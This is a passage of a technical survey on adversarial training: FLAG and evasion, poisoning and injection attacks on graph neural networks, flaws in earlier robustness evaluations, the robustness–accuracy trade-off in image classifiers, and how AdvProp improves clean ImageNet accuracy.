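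*Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests FLAG with a GCN on seven graphs. Three are the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, in which linked nodes usually have the same label. The other four are heterophilous, meaning linked nodes often have different labels. The paper also reports results for a GCN trained with random noise on its node features, the comparison missing from Kong and colleagues' experiments. The scores are accuracies over five runs.

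| Graph | Plain GCN | FLAG | Random noise on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn94 | 82.10 ± 0.34 | out of memory | 82.80 ± 0.22 |
| Chameleon | 64.56 ± 2.85 | 66.49 ± 2.48 | 66.45 ± 2.85 |
| Squirrel | 50.72 ± 0.69 | 50.10 ± 1.02 | 51.59 ± 1.63 |
| Film | 29.14 ± 0.62 | 29.23 ± 0.84 | 29.78 ± 1.16 |
| Cora | 87.28 ± 1.26 | 87.48 ± 0.95 | 88.09 ± 0.44 |
| Citeseer | 76.68 ± 1.64 | 75.48 ± 1.31 | 78.16 ± 1.59 |
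| Pubmed | 87.38 ± 0.66 | 87.88 ± 0.53 | 88.22 ± 0.22 |

FLAG scored higher than the plain GCN on four graphs and lower on two, but none of the six differences reaches twice its standard error. With five runs and standard deviations of up to nearly three points, differences like the 1.93-point rise on Chameleon and the 1.20-point fall on Citeseer can easily arise by chance, even though they are large compared with FLAG's gains on OGB. The Pubmed result may be the most informative, because its 0.50-point gain agrees in direction with the 0.78-point gain that Xue and colleagues found for the same backbone.

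FLAG's running out of memory on Penn94 is surprising, because it keeps only one pass in memory at a time. A likely cause is that it needs a gradient for every feature of every node. Ordinary training can store the feature matrix compactly if most features are zero, but the perturbation fills in every entry.

Random noise raised accuracy on all seven graphs. It matched FLAG on Chameleon and did better on the other five graphs where FLAG ran, although only the difference on Citeseer exceeds twice its standard error. The noise and FLAG's perturbations had separate size limits, so they were not compared at equal strength. The results still suggest that noise is worth trying first for higher clean accuracy on a small graph, since it needs no extra passes. Researchers have made the same comparison for language models.

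Yang and colleagues' own method, PerturbEmbedding, perturbs the states inside the network instead of the input features. They tested random and adversarial versions with three backbones on the seven graphs. The random version scored higher in 11 of the 21 settings and the adversarial version in the other 10.

The adversarial version in that near-tie uses a generator, a second network that learns to output perturbations, where FLAG takes gradient ascent steps. The two networks train in alternation, the generator to raise the loss and the GNN to lower it. The generator has to learn one rule that works for every node, whereas FLAG computes a fresh gradient for each perturbation. The generator may therefore find weaker perturbations, so comparing noise with FLAG's gradient steps could give a different result.

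PerturbEmbedding also had an advantage in the published comparison with FLAG. For each graph, the table lists the higher of the test scores from PerturbEmbedding's two versions, so it had two chances to score well and FLAG had only one.

The scores on Squirrel and Chameleon call for extra caution. Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, contains duplicate nodes, so a copy of a test node can end up in the training set. This rewards memorising and makes a regulariser look worse than it is. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) used a version without the duplicates, prepared by Platonov and colleagues. A plain GCN scored only 42.0% on that version, compared with 50.72% in Yang and colleagues' tests, although the set-ups differed in other ways too. Chameleon comes from the same Wikipedia collection and probably has the same problem.

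### Attacks on features and attacks on edges

An attacker can change a graph's node features, its edges, or both, as Zügner and colleagues' Nettack does. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the network has trained on clean data, while in a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data.

Most research on defence concerns edges. *GARNET* (2022), a defence against edge attacks, gives as one reason that these attacks are the harder problem, since edges are discrete. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) found that six of the seven defences it examined were not designed to resist feature changes. It also warns that Nettack strongly favours edge changes, so a defence that withstands Nettack may still fail against an attack on features alone.

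FLAG, by contrast, trains on changed features but not on changed edges, and a single new edge can alter a node's averaged features far more than FLAG's perturbations do. Suppose each of two papers on different subjects has three connections, including one to itself, and an attacker adds a citation between them. Each now has four connections, so in a GCN the new message has weight 1/√(4 × 4) = 0.25. If the second paper contains a word that neither the first paper nor its neighbours contain, the first paper's averaged value for that word rises from 0 to 0.25. With three passes and a step size of 0.001, FLAG changes that average by about 0.003 at most, so the new edge has more than 80 times the effect.

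*GraphDefense* (2019) takes a different view. It argues that adversarial training on features is equivalent to adversarial training on edges, and recommends it as a fast substitute that loses little performance. The algebra of the first layer shows what this equivalence involves. Write Â for the matrix of message weights, ΔA for a change to it and ΔX for a change to the features. Yang and colleagues use the same expansion to bring both kinds of perturbation into one framework:

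$$(\hat{A} + \Delta_A)X = \hat{A}X + \Delta_A X, \qquad \hat{A}(X + \Delta_X) = \hat{A}X + \hat{A}\Delta_X$$

A feature perturbation therefore has the same effect as an edge change in this layer if ÂΔX equals ΔA·X. In the example, features would have to move by about 0.25, far beyond FLAG's limits on OGB. The match also holds for only one layer, because the added edge carries messages in every later layer, while a feature perturbation doesn't change the edges. Training on perturbed features could protect against edge attacks if the perturbations were large enough, but perturbations of that size might well lower clean accuracy.

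### How earlier tests overstated robustness

Several teams had reported that adversarial training made graph networks more robust to edge attacks. Gosch and colleagues traced much of that improvement to the way the teams ran their tests.

The earlier tests were transductive, meaning that the training graph already included the test nodes, without their labels. This is a normal set-up for measuring clean accuracy, but it creates a loophole for evasion attacks, because the attacker's changes are the only new thing in the test graph. A network could store the clean graph during training and use it in place of the altered one at test time. Gosch and colleagues prove that this gives perfect robustness with no loss of clean accuracy, but it would be useless on a graph with new nodes.

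Self-training can exploit the loophole in practice. A first network trains normally and predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes, which include the test nodes. A second network then trains on all the nodes, using these predictions where it has no true label. Because the predictions come from the clean graph, the second network learns the labels that the first one predicted for the test nodes before the attack.

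On Cora, self-training accounted for most of a GCN's improvement against an attack that changed 10% of the edges. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training without self-training could reduce robustness. Gosch and colleagues then fully exploited the loophole with GPRGNN, a network that learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance. After self-training and adversarial training against a very strong attacker, it scored 82.0% on clean Cora and 81.7% when a PGD attack could change as many edges as the graph contained. The network had learned to rely on each node's own features and ignore the edges.

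They also objected that earlier attacks limited the total number of changed edges but not the number at any one node. On Cora-ML, another citation network, a 5% limit allows 798 changes, while most nodes have fewer than three edges. An attacker could therefore replace all of a node's neighbours, and its original label might then no longer be right. Their new attack, LR-BCD, also limits the changes at each node, usually to half the node's edges.

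Gosch and colleagues closed the loophole by removing the validation and test nodes from the training graph. They also used adaptive attacks, which target the defended network itself and can exploit its particular weaknesses. The table shows accuracy on Citeseer, with and without an LR-BCD attack on 25% of the edges.

| Backbone | Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Ordinary | 72.0% | 45.3% |
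| GCN | Self-training | 73.1% | 54.5% |
| GCN | Self-training and adversarial | 71.8% | 56.2% |
| GPRGNN | Ordinary | 74.2% | 50.8% |
| GPRGNN | Self-training | 73.7% | 63.7% |
| GPRGNN | Self-training and adversarial | 73.7% | 70.1% |

Adversarial training added 6.4 points to GPRGNN's accuracy under attack but only 1.7 to the GCN's. A GCN has a fixed rule for averaging over neighbours, so it can adapt less when some edges are false. Self-training still contributed more of the improvement than adversarial training did for both networks, although here it no longer leaked information about the test nodes.

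On this graph, adding adversarial training to self-training made the model more robust to edge attacks but hardly changed its clean accuracy, so it was not a useful regulariser. On the cleaned version of Squirrel, the full method lowered GPRGNN's clean accuracy from 40.0% with ordinary training to 37.8%, but raised its accuracy under the same attack from 28.4% to 33.8%.

These experiments perturbed edges, not features, and did not include FLAG. The transductive loophole applies to any evasion test of FLAG on a graph whose test nodes were present during training. It does not undermine FLAG's clean scores, which involve no attacker.

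### Defences under fair tuning

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) were concerned that attacks and defences look better or worse depending on how well researchers tune the networks. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, they ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six graphs. For each of five data splits on the smaller graphs, they chose every network's settings by its clean validation score, as someone deploying the network would.

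Tuning changed the results considerably. For one poisoning attack on a GIN, tuned networks and those with fixed settings differed by an average of 15 percentage points in the share of target nodes they misclassified. The choice of targets also mattered. Earlier tests mostly used nodes chosen by how confidently the network classified them, which tends to leave out nodes with many links. When Ngo and colleagues included those nodes, the attacks made plain networks misclassify only 5% to 28% of them.

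Some defences still worked well under this procedure. GNNGuard, which weakens or removes edges between dissimilar nodes, was the most effective on the citation networks. When the attacker could change one edge per target after training, the best attack on Cora succeeded on 32.1% of the targets against a plain GCN and 8.4% against GNNGuard. On Chameleon, where linked nodes often differ, GNNGuard removed every edge, so no edge attack could succeed, but the network no longer used the graph. Another defence, RUNG, kept the success rate of one-edge evasion attacks below 3% on Chameleon and Squirrel, although poisoning attacks reached 16% and 21%.

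These rates probably overstate the defences' strength. The attacker in the benchmark usually designs its changes on a surrogate, a separate network trained on the same data, and does not know which defence it faces. Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks built to defeat a particular defence. A simple baseline that picks edges using node degrees and features, without gradients, did more damage than every other attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings against defended networks, so the more elaborate attacks were evidently missing the defences' weak points. The evasion tests are also transductive, the set-up that Gosch and colleagues had advised against three years earlier.

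The benchmark does not include FLAG, so readers cannot tell from it where FLAG would rank. But it shows that small differences between defences mean little unless the researchers tuned all the networks the same way.

### FLAG under attack

Xue and colleagues tested networks trained with FLAG by adding Gaussian noise to the test features, which they call an "adversarial attack" although the noise was random. On noisy versions of ogbn-arxiv and Pubmed, a GCN trained with FLAG kept higher accuracy than one trained with CAP or in the ordinary way. They conclude that there is a trade-off between clean and noisy accuracy, since CAP scored higher than FLAG on the clean data.

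Noise is a poor substitute for an attack because its effects mostly cancel, as Szegedy and colleagues' tests on digits showed. Withstanding noise is useful when inputs come from faulty sensors, for example, but it is weak evidence of robust accuracy. The test was also transductive, so the networks had already processed the clean features of every test node.

A more serious test comes from Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*. In an injection attack, the attacker adds new nodes, such as fake accounts on a social network, and chooses their features and links without changing the existing nodes and edges. Some defences remove links between dissimilar nodes, so Chen and colleagues designed attacks whose new nodes resemble the nodes they connect to.

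They tested 38 networks, some defended and some not, on nodes that were not in the training graph. One group was made up of standard robust networks. Another added FLAG and layer normalisation, which rescales each node's state inside the network. The table shows the best accuracy in each group, first on clean data and then under the most damaging of ten attacks.

| Test | Robust networks | Networks with the added techniques |
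|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.00 → 61.59 | 87.29 → 75.25 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 71.27 → 60.72 | 71.40 → 63.57 |
| ogbn-arxiv, selected targets | 71.59 → 37.22 | 72.09 → 39.47 |

The added techniques helped a great deal on Cora and slightly on ogbn-arxiv. When the attacker concentrated on selected targets, even the best network in the stronger group scored below the 52.49% achieved by a network that ignored the edges. FLAG's own contribution is unclear, because each figure is the highest score in a group and layer normalisation may explain that score. The attacks were also not adaptive, because Chen and colleagues designed them on an ordinary three-layer GCN and then applied the altered graphs to every defence.

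Adversarial training also did well against injected nodes on an earlier leaderboard. On Aminer, a network of academic papers and authors, *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) ranks an adversarially trained GAT first among the defences and ranks the same architecture tenth without adversarial training. Their clean accuracies on the full test set were almost equal, at 67.93% and 68.02%. This supports adversarial training in general, but not necessarily with perturbations as small as FLAG's.

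A short literature search found no test of a FLAG-trained network against a strong adaptive attack on features or edges. For features, such a test would be simple to run. An attacker with access to the trained network could take many PGD steps on the features of unseen nodes, restart from several random points and repeat the attack at a range of radii. Any protection would probably be strongest near the size of FLAG's training perturbations and fade as the attacker's radius grew beyond it. For the graph networks on OGB, those perturbations never exceeded 0.03 per feature.

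## Image classifiers: robustness training lowers clean accuracy, AdvProp raises it

Training image classifiers on PGD perturbations can lower or raise their accuracy on clean images. Networks trained to resist attacks usually make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary networks. AdvProp, a method from 2019, also trains on PGD perturbations, but it keeps the clean images in training and normalises the two kinds of image separately. With the perturbation radius tuned for each network, it slightly improved clean accuracy on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

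### The clean accuracy lost to robustness training

In an early example, Mądry and colleagues' network lost about 8 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical loss on ImageNet at about 15 points. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that the loss on CIFAR-10 grew with the ℓ∞ radius. Clean accuracy was 92.20% with ordinary training, and with PGD training it was 89.64% at a radius of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255.

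Robust networks have improved a lot since then. Researchers now usually test them with AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, and compare them on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The CIFAR-10 scores below come from a March 2026 copy of the leaderboard in *Auto-ART* (2026). The ImageNet scores come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), which tested each network on 1,000 images, so they could be off by a point or two.

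| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide residual network, 2023 | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Larger wide residual network, 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-B, a transformer, 2024 | 79.1% | 53.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-S, 2023 | 75.0% | 53.6% |

Some networks are more robust than these. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists one from 2023 with 71.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and *VanillaBench* (2026) includes ImageNet networks with up to 64% robust accuracy. But the robust CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* still have lower clean accuracy (82% to 94%) than its undefended reference (99.44%). A substantial gap remains when the robust and undefended networks have the same architecture.

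*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the network misclassifies. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that are close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The 2023 network in the first row of the table has a natural error of 6.3% and a boundary error of 29.8%, for a total robust error of 36.1%.

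Their training method, TRADES, adds a penalty for the boundary error to the ordinary loss on clean images. The penalty is the divergence between the network's predictions on the clean and perturbed images, much as in virtual adversarial training. A setting β controls the penalty's weight, so a user can trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, however much data it is trained on. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

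Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier therefore gets higher clean accuracy by using the average of the weak features than by using the reliable feature.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. This moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. The attack cannot change the sign of the reliable feature, which is always 1 or −1. A classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

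Tsipras and colleagues proved a limit for every possible classifier on this problem. If its clean error is at most q and the radius is at least 2η, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \; \le \; \frac{p}{1-p} \, q$$

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The factor of 19 arises because the classifier cannot distinguish two kinds of input. On 5% of clean inputs, the reliable feature is wrong and only the weak features indicate the correct label. An attack on any of the other 95% makes the weak features wrong while the reliable feature stays right. Whenever the classifier follows the weak features over the reliable one, it classifies the first kind correctly but misclassifies the second, which is 19 times as common. It therefore loses 19 points of robust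 accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it gains above 95%.

Adversarial training on this problem gives the weak features no weight because of the ℓ1 penalty described in the section on linear regression. One unit of weight on a weak feature raises the average margin by 0.03 but lets the attacker lower it by 0.06. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that told handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold set by the radius.

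### Small training sets and MNIST

In the constructed problem, training data is unlimited. With few training examples, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise clean accuracy. The benefit was clearest on MNIST and weaker on CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet. It shrank as they added training examples, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

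Shrinkage in linear regression has the same pattern. Tsipras and colleagues add the condition that the label should really be insensitive to the perturbations. They suggest that this holds better for MNIST digits than for photographs.

With the full MNIST training set, ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of 99.31%. Adversarial training at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 gave 99.36%, a difference of five test images, while a radius of 0.3 lowered accuracy to 97.37%.

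The loss of clean accuracy at 0.3 was probably a failure of training. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, report that the earlier network had not converged, even after many epochs. When they changed the scale of the initial random weights, they reached the same level of robustness with no loss of clean accuracy. Their adversarially trained networks had lower test error than ordinary ones. This advantage was largest with few training images and disappeared as the training set grew.

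Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, also found that adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 barely changed clean accuracy on MNIST. It went from 99.20% to 99.31% for a small network and from 99.51% to 99.48% for a larger one. A network can therefore be fairly robust on MNIST without losing clean accuracy, but ordinary training already leaves so few errors that there is little room for improvement.

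### A staircase that needs more data

Raghunathan and colleagues asked whether adversarial training could hurt even if the ideal function is both accurate and robust. They built a regression problem where the input is usually a whole number and the correct output is the same number. Occasionally the input is slightly below or above a whole number, and the correct output is still that whole number, so 2.9 and 3.1 both map to 3. The true function is therefore a staircase with a flat step around each whole number.

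A straight line fits the whole numbers perfectly and is nearly right in between, and ordinary training finds it from a few examples. Adversarial training also requires an output of 3 at 2.9 and 3.1, so it has to learn a staircase, which is a more complicated function. The set of 40 examples left out many of the steps, and the adversarially trained model did badly on those. When 25,000 examples covered every step, adversarial training did slightly better than ordinary training because it also got the rare in-between inputs right. Training on this problem is a convex optimisation, so the worse result with 40 examples could not come from getting stuck in a poor solution.

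They then changed the problem so that the correct output was zero everywhere, with some noise in the training labels. The robust function was now a flat line, and adversarial training had lower test error than standard training at every sample size. In these two problems, adversarial training helped when robustness required a simpler function and hurt, at first, when it required a more complicated one.

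The CIFAR-10 results were more like those for the staircase. The loss of clean accuracy shrank as Raghunathan and colleagues increased the training set from 1,250 to 50,000 images, with radii from 1/255 to 4/255. This seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who found that more data made adversarial training look worse. Both could be right if the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks. Consistent with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training did slightly better at times with about 100 images.

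### Why correct extra data can raise the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that a linear regression can get worse after training on extra points with correct labels. Their example has three features, and we can set the true coefficients to (1, 0, 1). The only training input is (0, 0, 1), which determines the third coefficient but not the first two, so the minimum-norm solution sets those to zero.

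Adding the input (1, 1, 0), with its correct output of 1, means the first two coefficients must add up to 1. The solution with the smallest norm sets each to 0.5. The estimate of the first coefficient improves from 0 to 0.5, but the estimate of the second, which was exactly right, is now 0.5 too high.

Whether test error rises depends on how much each feature varies in the test data. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and the first two have variances λ₁ and λ₂, the expected squared errors are

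$$\text{before: } \lambda_1, \qquad \text{after: } \tfrac{1}{4}(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$$

With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75, but if the two variances are equal, it falls by half. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that correct extra data never raise the error if all features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or if the training inputs determine every coefficient. Enough training data meets the second condition and so removes the problem.

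Their remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled images to supply the missing data. A network trained in the ordinary way labels these images, and a second network then undergoes robustness training on both the original and the newly labelled images. They proved that, in linear regression without noise, robust self-training never gives a higher clean error than ordinary training. The results on CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images, were as follows.

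| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images raised the clean accuracy of PGD training by 4.5 points and its robust accuracy by 12.7. But ordinary training also benefits from unlabelled images, and the clean accuracy of robust self-training with PGD was still 4.6 points lower than that of ordinary self-training on the same images. So a shortage of data explains part of the loss on CIFAR-10, but half a million extra images did not remove the rest.

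Raghunathan and colleagues also tested training on small rotations and shifts of the image, which did not lower clean accuracy. Ordinary training gave 94.6%, training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts gave 95.0%, and training on a single random one gave 95.1%. Choosing the worst one made the network more robust to such changes but did not improve clean accuracy over using a single random one.

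### Are image classes too close together?

The strict trade-off in Tsipras and colleagues' problem depends on the classes overlapping after an attack. Yang and colleagues checked whether real image classes can overlap this way by measuring the ℓ∞ distance between images from different classes. An attacker can move each image by up to ε, so the classes stay apart if this distance is always greater than 2ε.

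| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

Yang and colleagues then proved that if every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every perturbation smaller than r. This classifier assigns each image to the nearest class, and a perturbation smaller than r cannot bring an image closer to another class than to its own. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

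The proof shows that such a classifier exists but gives little help in finding one. The classifier requires the distance to every possible image in a class. With only the training images to measure from, it becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which has no such guarantee on new images.

The distance measurements are also weaker evidence than they look. The ℓ∞ distance between two photographs is the difference at the pixel where they differ most, so almost any two photographs are far apart, even two of the same cat. Images with different labels would probably be just as far apart if the labels were random. Yang and colleagues are right that the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed may not describe real images, but they do not show that a network can learn a robust and accurate classifier from a realistic amount of data.

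Their experiments suggest that the networks overfit. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 99.84% of its clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of the test images, a gap of 16 points, compared with 6 for ordinary training. Dropout helped more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, it raised one robust method's clean accuracy from 92.39% to 95.19%, compared with 96.66% for ordinary training with dropout. On CIFAR-10, it raised the clean accuracy of PGD training from 83.51% to 85.20%, still more than 8 points below ordinary training.

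Raghunathan and colleagues give a more intuitive argument that robustness and accuracy are compatible. People hardly notice these perturbations, so human vision is both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use features that people ignore.

### Useful features that people cannot see

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested whether medical images contain such features. They used five small-image datasets from MedMNIST, a collection that covers tissue slides, X-rays and several kinds of scan.

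They first trained an ordinary network. For each training image that it classified correctly, they picked another class at random and computed a perturbation of at most 4/255 that made the network predict that class. They then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like the original images with random labels. The only systematic link between image and label is in the perturbations.

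A new network trained on these images scored well above chance on the original test images and labels. Its balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the classes, was 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary network must therefore have learned patterns that small perturbations can reverse but that also help classify real images. These are the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' model.

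Mouton and colleagues then used TRADES to train networks to rely less on such features. Clean accuracy fell on all five datasets, by 2 to 12 points. But accuracy on test images with artificial corruptions, such as blur, noise or altered contrast, was much higher on four of the five.

| Dataset | Training | Clean test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
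| PathMNIST | TRADES | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST | TRADES | 72.60% | 60.90% |

The weak features were apparently specific to images produced in the same way as the training images. Adversarial training can therefore raise accuracy under a distribution shift while lowering it on ordinary test data, so whether to use it depends on which kind of data the network will be used on. Mouton and colleagues did not test differences between hospitals or scanners, which blur and noise only roughly approximate. Training on corrupted images might also have helped the ordinary networks.

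### Recent attempts to reduce the loss

Some recent methods perturb certain training images less. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied boundary samples, which are images that the network classifies correctly but can misclassify after a perturbation of less than 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual CIFAR-10 radius. When they reduced the training perturbation on these images to 0.8/255 or to zero, clean accuracy rose and robustness hardly changed. Reducing the perturbation on the other images made the network much less robust. Full-strength perturbations on boundary samples therefore seem to lower clean accuracy while adding almost no robustness.

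Their method, RAAT, uses weaker perturbations for boundary samples and adds a second regulariser. The regulariser blends two perturbed copies of an image and penalises the network if its prediction for the result differs from a blend, in the same proportions, of its predictions for the unperturbed versions. On CIFAR-10, RAAT changed the scores of PGD training as follows, averaged over three runs.

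| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.92 → 83.69 | 46.74 → 47.94 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49 → 87.54 | 50.96 → 51.76 |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose, so PGD training had not reached the best possible trade-off between them. But the larger network's gain in clean accuracy is well within random variation, and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 still gives clean accuracy several points higher.

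A larger improvement comes from a different task, recognising where a photograph was taken by finding its best match in a database. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) starts from networks that can already do this and compares plain adversarial training with its own method, ARAFT. On a network called SuperVLAD, ARAFT found the right place for 47.3% of attacked photographs and lost 4.6 points on clean ones. Plain adversarial training exceeded that robustness only after losing 14.3 points on clean photographs, although it eventually reached 56.1%.

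### How AdvProp works

Xie and colleagues wanted higher clean accuracy and did not set out to build a defence. They suspected that adversarial and clean images differ too much in their statistics for one set of normalisation layers to handle both. Their method, AdvProp, trains on the sum of two losses:

$$L(\theta, x, y) \; + \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

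Goodfellow and colleagues had already combined clean and adversarial losses. AdvProp added a second set of batch-normalisation layers, so that clean and adversarial images each have their own mean and variance.

Suppose a unit's output has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. In an equal mixture, the mean is 1 and the variance is 2. A typical clean image, with an output of 0, gets a normalised value of (0 − 1)/√2, or about −0.71. With separate statistics it gets 0, as in ordinary training.

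One AdvProp update has four steps:

1. Take a batch of clean images and run PGD against the network with the auxiliary normalisation layers switched on, which gives an adversarial copy of each image.
2. Run the clean images through the network with the main normalisation layers and compute their loss.
3. Run the adversarial copies through the same network with the auxiliary normalisation layers and compute theirs.
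4. Add the two losses and update the weights once.

Clean and adversarial images share all the other layers, so what the network learns from adversarial images also affects its predictions on clean ones. The auxiliary layers add only about 0.5% to the number of weights in a large network, and the user discards them after training.

AdvProp's main drawback is the extra computation. With five PGD steps, each update needs five passes for the attack and two for the losses, seven times as many as ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) gives the same figure and proposes a faster version that mainly reduces the computation used for adversarial images.

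### AdvProp on ImageNet

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp with radii from 1/255 to 4/255 on EfficientNets, a family of networks that runs from the small B0 to the large B7. The table gives clean ImageNet accuracy for the smallest and largest radii.

| Network | Ordinary training | AdvProp, 1/255 | AdvProp, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
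| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

The larger networks gained more and could use larger perturbations. Increasing the radius to 6/255 raised B7's accuracy slightly further, to 85.3%. B0 did best at the smallest radius and lost accuracy at 4/255. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong perturbations. Mądry and colleagues had also found that robustness training needs large networks.

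The headline gains are for each network's best radius, and Xie and colleagues compared the radii on the same images they used for the final scores. The small gains are therefore a little less certain than they look. B7 gained at least 0.5 points at every radius, so its improvement does not depend on which radius is chosen.

AdvProp helped more on difficult images. It raised B7's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on photographs with their textures replaced by those of paintings. It lowered B7's error measure from 59.4 to 52.9 on ImageNet-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. As with the medical images, the benefit was larger when the test data differed from the training data, but AdvProp also raised clean accuracy.

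AdvProp also combined well with AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image changes such as rotation and shearing. Over basic augmentation, AutoAugment alone raised B7's accuracy by 0.5 points, AdvProp alone by 0.9 and the two together by 1.2. For B0, the combination was less accurate than AutoAugment alone.

When Xie and colleagues removed either the projection or the random start from PGD, the accuracy of B3, B5 and B7 changed by no more than 0.1 points. FLAG also drops the projection, and this result suggests that it loses little by doing so. Wong and colleagues found that the random start matters a great deal for single-step robustness training, but it had little effect on AdvProp's clean accuracy.

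The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) lists several other methods that use adversarial examples to improve performance on clean data. One improved models that combine images with text, for tasks such as answering questions about a picture.

### Which difference changes the outcome

AdvProp and standard robustness training can use the same attack on the same images. They differ in whether training includes clean images, whether clean and adversarial images have separate batch-norm statistics, and often in the perturbation radius. Experiments have tested each difference at least partly separately from the others.

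Xie and colleagues' EfficientNet-B3 results, all with a radius of 4/255, show the effect of the first two. The third figure is approximate because they report only its difference from AdvProp.

| Training images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 78.2% |
| Adversarial first, then clean | 81.5% |
| Clean and adversarial together, shared statistics | about 81.3% |
| Clean and adversarial together, separate statistics (AdvProp) | 81.8% |
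| Clean only | 81.7% |

For this network, keeping clean images in the training data recovered most of the lost accuracy, and using separate batch-norm statistics for clean and adversarial images added about half a point. Training on clean images at the end worked about as well as mixing them in throughout.

Tsipras and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, with shared statistics. Ordinary training gave 92.20%.

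| Radius | Adversarial images only | Half clean, half adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 90.13% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 88.27% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 84.72% |

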